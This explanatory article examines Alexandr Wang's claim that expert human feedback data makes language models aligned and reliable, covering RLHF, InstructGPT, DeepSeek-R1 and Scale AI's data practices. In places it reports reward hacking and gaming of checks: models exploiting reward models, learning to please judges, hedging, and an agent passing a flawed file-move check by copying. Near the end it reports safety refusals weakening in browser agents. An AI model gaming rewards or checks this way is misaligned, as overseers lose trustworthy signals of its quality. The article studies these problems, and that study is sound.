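# Alexandr Wang on human feedback data as the route to aligned and reliable AI models

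## How human feedback trains a language model

Alexandr Wang is an American technology executive who has led AI at Meta since June 2025. In 2016, at nineteen, he founded Scale AI, which sells data for training AI systems. Scale first supplied makers of self-driving cars with road scenes that had the pedestrians and signs marked, and later supplied written answers, rankings and corrections for language models. As chief executive, Wang argued that data made with human experts turns a raw language model into a useful and dependable one. In a 2024 interview, ChinaTalk's *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, he called the product of training on internet text "super smart, but not useful", and said both the usefulness and many of the safety controls come from later training. Scale AI went further in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), calling reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "critical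 for developing responsible, safe, and accurate AI". RLHF turns people's judgements of a model's answers into a training signal.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) slightly better. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on more than 300 billion tokens, by Scale AI's count. A network that predicts text this well has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, but nothing in its training favours answering a question over continuing the text. One writing assignment may well follow another on a web page, so when OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for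 a short story about a frog that time-travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments.

The frog example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who picked their prompts to show such contrasts. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that did write the story. The difference came from post-training, which is all the later training that shapes how a model behaves. The main training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second, sustained for a day), against 3,640 for GPT-3. Even with human labour included, post-training cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

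### The three steps of RLHF

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers, who are paid to write and compare answers, write a good answer to each prompt in a set. The developer then trains the model to imitate those answers, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the labelers. After a single pass through the data, the model started to get worse at predicting answers held back from training, the usual measure of progress. The researchers made sixteen passes anyway because people liked the resulting answers better.

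Writing answers is slow, and a person can often recognise a better answer than he or she could write. So in the second step the labelers compare answers that the model has produced, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward. What connects rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

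P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. For every comparison, training lowers the quantity −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser), which is small when the reward model scored the winner well above the loser and large when it had the order wrong. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, because only the difference between rewards matters, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the labelers' own written answers had an average reward of 0. They also had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

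In the third step the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person looks at these answers during training. The algorithm maximises

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the model writes, π(y|x) the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π_SFT(y|x) its probability under the model from step one. The first term is the reward.

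The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is zero for an answer that both models give equally often and grows as the new model favours the answer more than the old one did. The coefficient β scales the penalty. With β at 0.1, making an answer ten times as likely subtracts 0.23 units of reward. Developers need the penalty because the reward model was trained on answers much like the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable for answers that differ more. Enough training against those scores therefore raises them while true quality falls (overoptimization).

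In the third term, z is ordinary text from the pretraining corpus, and γ weights a bonus for still predicting it well. Ouyang and colleagues added this term after finding that RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising β did not fix this. The extra term made the declines smaller on every test, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on some.

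### Where to go in Florence

Wang illustrated the method in an interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2024), *An Interview with Scale AI CEO Alex Wang About the Data Pillar*. A model gives two answers to "Where should I go in Florence?", a person picks the better one, and this happens over and over. Wang called it "a very naive method at its core", though still in some ways the state of the art. Suppose that answer A proposes a morning at the Uffizi gallery and an evening stroll across the river, while answer B lists twenty churches. The reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a judge will pick A.

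If 100 judges compare the two answers and 73 choose A, the best gap between the reward model's scores for A and B is about 1, however long training runs. Each judgement moves the gap in proportion to how badly the model predicted it. At that gap, a vote for A pushes it up by 0.27 and a vote for B pushes it down by 0.73, so the 73 votes for A cancel the 27 for B. If 95 judges chose A, the votes would balance at a gap of 2.9, and if the judges split evenly, they would balance at zero. If the judges were unanimous, the votes would never balance, and the gap would widen until training stopped.

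A reward gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. A misspelled street name that every judge notices can produce a wider gap than a serious fault that half of them miss.

Disagreement also has an effect during reinforcement learning. Without the γ term, the best possible solution to the objective gives each answer its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the total is 1. If the starting model gives only A and B, equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model gives A 73% of the time, matching the judges. With β = 0.1, it gives A about 22,000 times as often as B. The training has worked as designed, but the 27 people who wanted churches now have practically no influence on what a visitor hears.

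### InstructGPT

A 2022 paper is old for this field, but it remains a useful case because so little of the later practice is public. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains the methods, but its online edition ranks the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process: as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with the methods for collecting it.

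OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale and the freelancing site Upwork. According to No Priors, a podcast on which Wang appeared in 2024, Scale also played a part in OpenAI's earlier experiments on GPT-2. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI chose them with a screening test of how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, so the data reflect OpenAI's preferences as well as the labelers'.

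In the best-known result, labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). Some of that gap arose because GPT-3 failed to recognise requests. It did better when a few worked examples were placed before each prompt, and InstructGPT's share fell to 71%. Training on demonstrations alone produced a model that outperformed GPT-3 with those examples, and training on comparisons improved it further.

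In a comparison that bears directly on Wang's claim, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using roughly a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, although its human data covered only some tens of thousands of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the public collections' emphasis on tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The result supports the view that human data matched to what customers ask for can be more effective than a far larger amount of poorly matched data. However, the test favoured InstructGPT because its prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts.

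Two labelers who compared the same answers made the same choice 72.6% of the time. In a separate group, whose judgements were not used in training, the rate was 77.3%. These rates measure how often two people agree, not the share of people who prefer answer A. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% would put 83.6% of judges on the majority side (0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726), which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6. Real pairs vary, and some split opinion almost evenly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, reported that researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% where they had discussed the comparison. Some disagreement probably comes from one judge missing what another saw, though discussion can also produce agreement because one person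 tires of arguing.

Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were judged by only one contractor each, to save money. Reward models trained on these comparisons predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as two contractors agreed with each other. They predicted the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

### Preferred, correct and aligned

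Saying that human feedback works can mean that people like the answers, that the answers are correct, or that the model has the aims its developers intended. InstructGPT is strong evidence that people like the answers. But when the same workforce supplies the training data and the final ratings, a model can score well by fitting the quirks of that workforce. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already raised this concern about its own results. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed it with their separate group of labelers, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, though they came from the same two vendors as the original group.

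People can prefer an answer that is wrong. Suppose that answer A sends the visitor to the Uffizi on a Monday, when the gallery is closed. A judge who does not know the opening hours will still pick A, and the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", which applies to the choice between galleries and churches but not to opening hours. InstructGPT's record on accuracy is mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger versions improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though people preferred its answers to those of a model a hundred times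 larger. Labelers' preferences could also make answers worse. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Its developers suspect that they had told labelers to reward humility and that the reward model had learned to reward hedging.

Alignment in the full sense, where a model pursues what people intend, is even harder to infer from comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their model to be honest, but honesty depends on whether a model's output matches what it in some sense believes. They could not inspect those beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. They also said explicitly that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and had not captured "human values". The model usually followed a user's instructions even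 when doing so could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The training signal also has a limitation that more comparisons of the same kind would not remove. One model might aim to plan the visitor a good trip, while another aims only for the judge's approval. As long as the judge can tell a good itinerary from a bad one, both models give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so the training has no basis for favouring the first.

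## Wang's argument that expert human data is the limiting ingredient

In the interviews he gave as Scale's chief executive, Wang's case for human data was mostly about what models can do, and he said little about whether they share their developers' aims. His case began before language models. As a student, he trained a network to recognise emotions in photographs of faces by taking the code from a tutorial on a different image task and swapping in a new dataset. Twelve hours later he had a network that, by his account, easily beat other methods. The data was "doing all the actual programming", he told Thompson. He also wanted to put a camera in his fridge to catch roommates stealing his food, but gave up after two hours because the project would have needed an astronomical number of pictures of food, he recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Better AI Through Better Data* (2022).

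### Why post-training needs experts

By 2024 Wang had applied the idea to language models. He told ChinaTalk that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022 and that nobody had since pretrained a massively better model. He credited the progress since then to post-training, which he said depends on "frontier data", his term for complex, expert-made data that the internet lacks. He said that safety controls are added at this stage but did not describe them.

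Wang's next premise was that a model can learn almost no skill without data that demonstrates it. A developer who wants a model to do a financial analyst's job can get the analyst's spreadsheets, but not the unrecorded reasoning behind them. Wang said the same of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. "Basically, no agent really works", he said in George and Wang's *Unlocking AI’s Future* (2024), a conversation with the venture capitalist David George. Models of the time did badly when they had to look something up, write a short program and then draw a chart. Wang's explanation was that the internet has plenty of finished work but few records of people switching between programs, hitting errors and going back. Agents have improved a great deal since, so his description is out of date, but his explanation could still be right.

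Wang told Thompson that even a developer who trained on everything people had ever written would run out of text by 2027 or 2028, a limit he called the data wall. He also said that most of the executives at a dinner of AI chief executives thought data would run out before computing power or electricity. Wang had a commercial interest in this argument because his company sold expert human data.

The argument also depends on skills not transferring much from one field to another. If they transferred well, a few good datasets might be enough. On No Priors, Wang said that he expected very limited generality, and compared the path to human-level AI to curing cancer, where researchers have to tackle each type separately. On that view, each capability would need its own data.

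### Synthetic data and its ceiling

Developers could try to get past the data wall with synthetic data, which models generate themselves. Wang thought this had a clear limit. He accepted that it works well for teaching a model something another model already does, but saw no obvious way for the model being trained to learn more than that. He told ChinaTalk that synthetic data might triple the size of a dataset before it became repetitive, and called the gain "a one-time bump".

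Wang wanted experts and models to work together to produce data for new abilities. In an example he gave Thompson, a model drafts an answer to a moral question, and an expert criticises the draft a few times and then edits it. This takes less time than writing an answer from scratch. George and Wang add that developers should first measure exactly what a model cannot do, and then order data to fill those gaps.

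Wang thought experts could be put to better use than in RLHF, where choosing between two answers teaches a model only coarsely what people prefer. He pointed to process supervision, a method OpenAI had published, in which an expert marks each step of a model's reasoning. His example was finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. The model identifies the triangle, applies Pythagoras' theorem, writes 3² + 4² = x² and solves for x. If it answered 25, a judge comparing final answers could only prefer another answer, while an expert marking the steps could show that the model forgot to take the square root. Wang judged all such methods by how much a model improves for each "ounce of human brainpower".

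### Why Wang expected people to stay

In the 2022 talk, Wang said that all future AI systems would rely heavily on human insight, if only because people would have to oversee them. Asked on No Priors two years later when human expertise would stop adding anything, he answered "Never". He argued that people pursue goals over a lifetime, while models learn from small samples of human thought. He also noted that models make strange mistakes, such as decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places but failing on one that shifts it by eight. This suggested to Wang that human and machine intelligence differ enough for a person working with a model to outperform the model alone, a conclusion that follows only if the person can tell when the model is wrong.

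He gave another reason in TIME's *Former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang on AI’s Potential and Its ‘Deficiencies’*, an interview from April 2025. Asked why nobody had automated AI data work, he said the question was close to a tautology. Data work targets the things that models do badly, and a model that could already produce the right data would not need it. He said people would keep finding new weaknesses as models spread through the economy. His argument gives good reason to expect new weaknesses, but it does not show that people must supply the corrections. For example, a model can get feedback on a failing program from a compiler instead of an expert.

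In his *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2023) to a US Senate forum, Wang also said that the best way for the Defense Department to ensure that AI is safe to deploy was to require testing first, with stricter tests for riskier uses. He asked Congress for $100 million for testing and $500 million for preparing government datasets. In CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), he also recommended monitoring systems after deployment, because they will encounter cases that no test anticipated.

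Experts are clearly useful for testing a model, even if they have nothing left to teach it. Scale wrote new mathematics problems that could not have been in any model's training data, and Wang told No Priors that some models scored much worse on them than would be expected from their published results.

Wang has said little directly about alignment. He told ChinaTalk that someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had described pretraining as producing an alien, which the developer must then get to do its bidding. In March 2025 he published a policy paper with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. TIME quotes its warning that superintelligent AI would be "the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb". Neither statement explains how expert data would give a model the aims its developers intend. When Wang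 discussed practical safety measures, he usually meant testing, monitoring and standards.

### Training on verifiable rewards

Within a few months of the 2024 interviews, training with verifiable rewards put Wang's claims about missing reasoning data and the synthetic ceiling to a hard test. A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from an automatic check instead of a person's opinion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games as suitable fields. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the first open, large-scale demonstration of this training in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without imitating any human-written solutions.

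Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 solutions to each. A program gave points for a correct final answer, or for code that passed a set of tests, and for putting the reasoning between the required markers. It did not grade the reasoning. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compared each solution's reward r_i with the rewards of the other solutions to the same question:

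A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes a solution more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if A_i is negative. As in RLHF, a penalty discourages large departures from a reference version of the model.

If all 16 solutions have the right format and four are correct, each correct one gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, that one gets 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this training can make it solve the problem reliably.

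R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions, and no person had to grade them. The solutions grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. In one solution, an intermediate version stopped, wrote "Wait, wait" and reworked an equation from the start.

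Wang thought developers would have to teach this kind of behaviour with records of experts at work. Guo and colleagues agreed with him that the answers people write down often leave out reflection and checking, but they concluded that imitating such answers could hold a model back. They also declined to use reward models for reasoning tasks, including ones that score individual steps, because a model in large-scale training tends to find ways to exploit them.

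R1-Zero also went far beyond the ceiling Wang had described, although it learned from its own output. His reasoning holds for unfiltered output, but a check adds new information by showing which of the model's 16 attempts worked. DeepSeek later used R1's reasoning to train smaller models, which fits Wang's view that synthetic data is good at passing on an existing skill.

People had still contributed a great deal before reinforcement learning began. Guo and colleagues say the model could produce plausible solutions for the check to select from because its pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Someone also had to supply the questions. There were about 208,000 of them, based on the paper's figures of 10,400 steps, 32 questions per step and 1.6 passes through the data.

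A proof checker or a test suite can confirm a solution that no expert has found, so this kind of training does not limit a model to the skill of the people who set the problems. Guo and colleagues expected models trained this way to surpass people at tasks a verifier can judge, however hard those tasks are for humans.

### Where DeepSeek still used human data

R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it wrote badly on general subjects. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table compares the stages on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers over reference answers.

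| Model | Training stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Verifiable rewards for reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Verifiable and preference rewards together | 79.8% | 87.6% |

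Between Dev1 and Dev2, verifiable rewards added 15 points in mathematics and about 6 on AlpacaEval, while the score on ArenaHard, a similar preference test, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage, which brought in preferences, added under 2 points in mathematics and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. These results support Wang's expectation of limited transfer, at least for one model in early 2025.

DeepSeek's training methods give less support to Wang's claim that people must supply the missing data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that DeepSeek's second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, many of them the model's own best solutions. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers, which an earlier DeepSeek model judged in place of human labelers. That model compared each pair four times, with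 the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

This substitute had limits. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training could make the model exploit the reward model. Guo and colleagues report that for tasks without a reliable reward signal, they used human annotation to create fine-tuning examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. They named writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

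### Who builds the checks

According to Guo and colleagues, the key to reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. Wang had allowed for much of this in 2024, when he told ChinaTalk that developers could also get past the data wall by building game-like environments in which models learn through reinforcement. He named producing these environments as a bottleneck alongside frontier data, and said that experts would have to build them and that there was "no free lunch". On this version of his argument, experts would design problems and checks instead of writing solutions.

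Models are now taking over some of that work too. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes the training of agents that operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons. Writing the tasks by hand is expensive, because the instruction, the starting state of the computer and the check must all agree. The developers therefore had a system generate the tasks automatically, subject to the rule

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

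where R is the check, E₀ the state of the computer at the start and E* a state in which the task is complete. The rule rejects a check that passes before the agent has done anything, and one that fails a correct result.

A check can give 0 at the start of a task and 1 at the end, as required, and still be wrong. Suppose the task is to move a file to another folder, and the check only looks for the file in the new folder. An agent that copies the file and leaves the original behind also passes. *UI-Mate* adds a second stage that stress-tests the checks and repairs them. As such repair becomes more reliable, experts are needed for less of the environment that Wang wants them to build.

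Even a developer with a perfect check for correctness must decide what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer who can verify correctness may also care about style, consistency or length, and has to choose how much each should count.

### Work without an automatic check

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards need a verifiable truth. A good strategy memo has no such truth to check against, so for this kind of work developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A rubric for the Florence itinerary might require that each museum is open on the proposed day and that the walks are a reasonable length. A model scores the answer on each criterion, and the developer combines the scores into a reward. An expert who writes one rubric can influence the training on thousands of answers,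 which is a good return by Wang's own measure. However, the reward depends heavily on how well the judging model applies the criteria.

Wang told TIME that models that seem very smart turn out to be deficient when people try them on the main tasks of a job. Guo and colleagues reported a related difficulty in training, calling it an open challenge to scale up reinforcement learning for complex tasks that no reliable reward model can evaluate. Wang's case for experts is strongest on such tasks, but the lack of a good reward does not show that more expert-made examples would correct the deficiency.

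## What Scale sells as alignment, and how the data is made and checked

Scale sells human judgement under several names. Its *Data Engine* product page offers developers "world-class RLHF, data generation, model evaluation, safety, and alignment". The page's list of services covers writing example answers, RLHF, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and evaluation, but has no entry for alignment. Scale describes RLHF as applying human preferences to model outputs.

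Scale AI also uses the phrase "evaluation and alignment data" for work done through Outlier, its platform for contractors who write and judge model answers. Some contractors teach models to recognise harmful prompts and respond to them properly, which Scale calls a relatively small part of what they do. Scale says it warns contributors about disturbing material, lets them opt out and offers weekly wellness sessions. The contractors' work fits a model's outputs to people's preferences, including those about safety, so Scale's description supports only the narrow sense of alignment. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service*, a commentary on the business, suggests how a safety term came to be used so broadly. RLHF once looked like a limited market for safety-conscious developers, then became central to performance in areas such as mathematics.

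Scale also added the word "alignment" to the name of its research lab, SEAL, after the lab had opened. McKay's launch report, *Scale AI Launches New Safety Lab to Advance AI Evaluations*, gave the name as Safety, Evaluations and Analysis Lab, and Wang also used "Analysis" in his Senate statement of 6 December 2023. Scale AI's announcement, *SEAL* (2023), is dated 8 November and now reads "Alignment", but its web address still contains "analysis", so Scale evidently changed the text later. The programme hardly changed. McKay listed safety benchmarks, more reproducible tests, automated rating and red teaming, and the revised announcement lists the same items plus tools to help human raters. In March 2026, Liu's *Introducing Scale Labs* announced a wider programme that extends SEAL's work to agents, training methods and ways of controlling AI systems.

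### How Scale labeled data for GPT-2

The most detailed public record of how Scale labels data dates from 2019, when OpenAI was training GPT-2 on human preferences. OpenAI wanted judgements during training so that people would always be rating the latest version of the model. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, this meant about 5,000 labels an hour, each returned within 30 minutes. That left no time for labelers to check one another's work, which was the usual safeguard.

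Each request contained a passage of text and four possible continuations. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. In one continuation, he stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them. A freelancer had to pick the most "positive and happy" of the four, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. Scale sent back the number of the chosen continuation, and OpenAI added it to the reward model's training set. The reward model learned to predict the choice with the formula

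P(b chosen) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_0) + e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3))

where r_0 to r_3 are the rewards of the four continuations and b is one of them. With only two continuations, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

To check the freelancers, Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers. These labelers judged many samples, and Scale kept those that several of them agreed on. Its software added these to the freelancers' queue as hidden tests, estimated each person's accuracy and removed those who did badly. Scale also ran audits and sometimes compared labels with a few that OpenAI's researchers had made.

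The speed weakened these checks, because OpenAI might already have trained on a careless worker's choices by the time Scale identified that person. The hidden tests also came from the original GPT-2, while the real tasks came from a model that was changing, so the two became easier to tell apart as training went on.

Hidden tests of this kind also miss any mistake that the trusted labelers share. When raters picked one of four summaries of a Reddit post, two OpenAI researchers agreed 61% of the time, two Scale labelers agreed 46% of the time, and a researcher and a labeler agreed 38% of the time. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. The labelers may therefore have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', although the 38% has a margin of five points either way.

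OpenAI suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether a summary copied the original text, because that is quick. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Their preference was partly justified, because copying kept the summaries accurate and OpenAI had told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. OpenAI concluded that data quality was the limiting factor. It planned to collect labels in batches, which would leave time for checks, and suggested asking people to describe a summary's faults instead of choosing a favourite.

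In another failure, the labelers judged the text correctly but had no way to raise the alarm. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to produce sexually explicit text from any starting point, because labelers had rated such text lowest. The researchers suggested letting any labeler stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop an assembly line.

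### Experts and rubrics

Scale has since moved towards subject experts, gradually hiring better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Interconnects estimated that Meta spent $6 million to $10 million on more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models, or less than $10 each. A doctor's time costs far more, so how a developer uses it matters.

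Scale's researchers tested one use of it, the rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model on questions in medicine and science (the Wang here is Anthony, not Alexandr). For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Another model then judged whether each new answer met them. In one version of the method the reward was

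r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

with a weight of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. Correcting the whole deficit would take 780 units, but a safe dose for the first four hours is about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that applies the right formula, uses the patient's data correctly and then recommends all 780 units at once would meet one essential and one important criterion, and score 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. An answer that gives no dose and only warns against rapid correction would score 0.9/5.3 = 0.17. Training on these scores would favour the dangerous answer over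 the unhelpful one, because points for correct arithmetic can make up for a harmful recommendation.

Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights for the rubric's criteria brittle. They got better results by showing the judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with having the judge score without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

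| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert knowledge helped, and basing the rubric on an expert's reference answer added about four points. But rubrics that a model wrote from that answer worked about as well as rubrics written by people, and imitating the experts' answers directly gave the worst result. This is good evidence for Wang's view that developers should get more out of each hour of expert work, though it also means they may need fewer hours.

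The gains are less certain than they appear. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat scoring against a reference answer, but their table shows a difference of 0.3 points. They also used the same judge model in training and in the final HealthBench grading, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond is less prone to this problem because its questions have fixed answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

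Rubrics have since spread, including to tasks that a program can check. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution even when the final answer is right. Liu describes a Scale project that generates rubrics for software repairs and uses them to grade the repairs without running tests.

### Spam, weak vetting and wrong answers

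In 2025 the magazine Inc. reported that spammers had overrun Scale's work for Google. Futurism, summarising the report, says they exploited weak security and vetting to get paid for bogus work. According to AllMind AI's *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, the evidence came from internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024, and the submissions included gibberish and AI-written text. This is serious evidence about who was getting onto the platform, but it does not establish how much of the bad work reached Google's training data, which depends on what Scale caught first.

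A critical essay, *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, extends the complaint to the expert programmes. It cites leaked documents as evidence that Scale hired for these programmes in bulk without proper vetting. It also cites an Africa Uncensored investigation that found highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while poorly paid workers did the tasks. If that is right, customers could not tell from the word "expert" who had made the data. Scale's filters also wrongly excluded some contractors. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets that marked some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". Scale told Business Insider, which had found the files, that it was investigating.

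Scale now describes checks aimed at these problems. According to Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), AI agents review every annotation and human experts handle the difficult cases. Other software looks for gibberish, suspicious behaviour and answers that a language model probably wrote. Scale says that the AI laboratories it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. That figure measures customer satisfaction at delivery, so its usefulness depends on how closely customers check the data. OpenAI, for example, discovered the copying problem in its GPT-2 data only after training on it.

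The clearest measurement of errors comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard questions produced by Scale and the Center for AI Safety, with Wang among the senior authors. Scale AI said that experts had reviewed 13,000 questions and cut them to 3,000, and its research director described the answers as "unambiguous". FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, then checked the chemistry and biology questions that had no images and found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, 2025). The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

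FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the test. The organisers wanted questions that leading models got wrong, but a model also appears to be wrong when the official answer is incorrect. If 50 out of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer and models solve 80% of the other 950, keeping only the questions that models miss leaves 190 sound ones and about 50 faulty ones. The filtering alone raises the error rate from 5% to about 21%.

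Scale responded by revising the paper and running its own check. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that this check found an 18% error rate on a set of health-related questions, or 25% under a different rule for counting expert disagreement. Scale's estimate is lower than FutureHouse's, but Scale still acknowledges a large problem.

Scale also uses this filter in data it sells for training. It describes a product in which every item makes at least two leading models fail "for valid reasons". Without a careful check of those reasons, the filter would again collect items with wrong answers, and a model trained on them would lose reward for answering correctly.

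### What Scale's tests found about honesty

SEAL's researchers have also tested models trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation. Scale AI reports that these models refused less often once they could operate a web browser. Contributors who teach a chatbot to refuse may therefore have to repeat much of that work for an agent.

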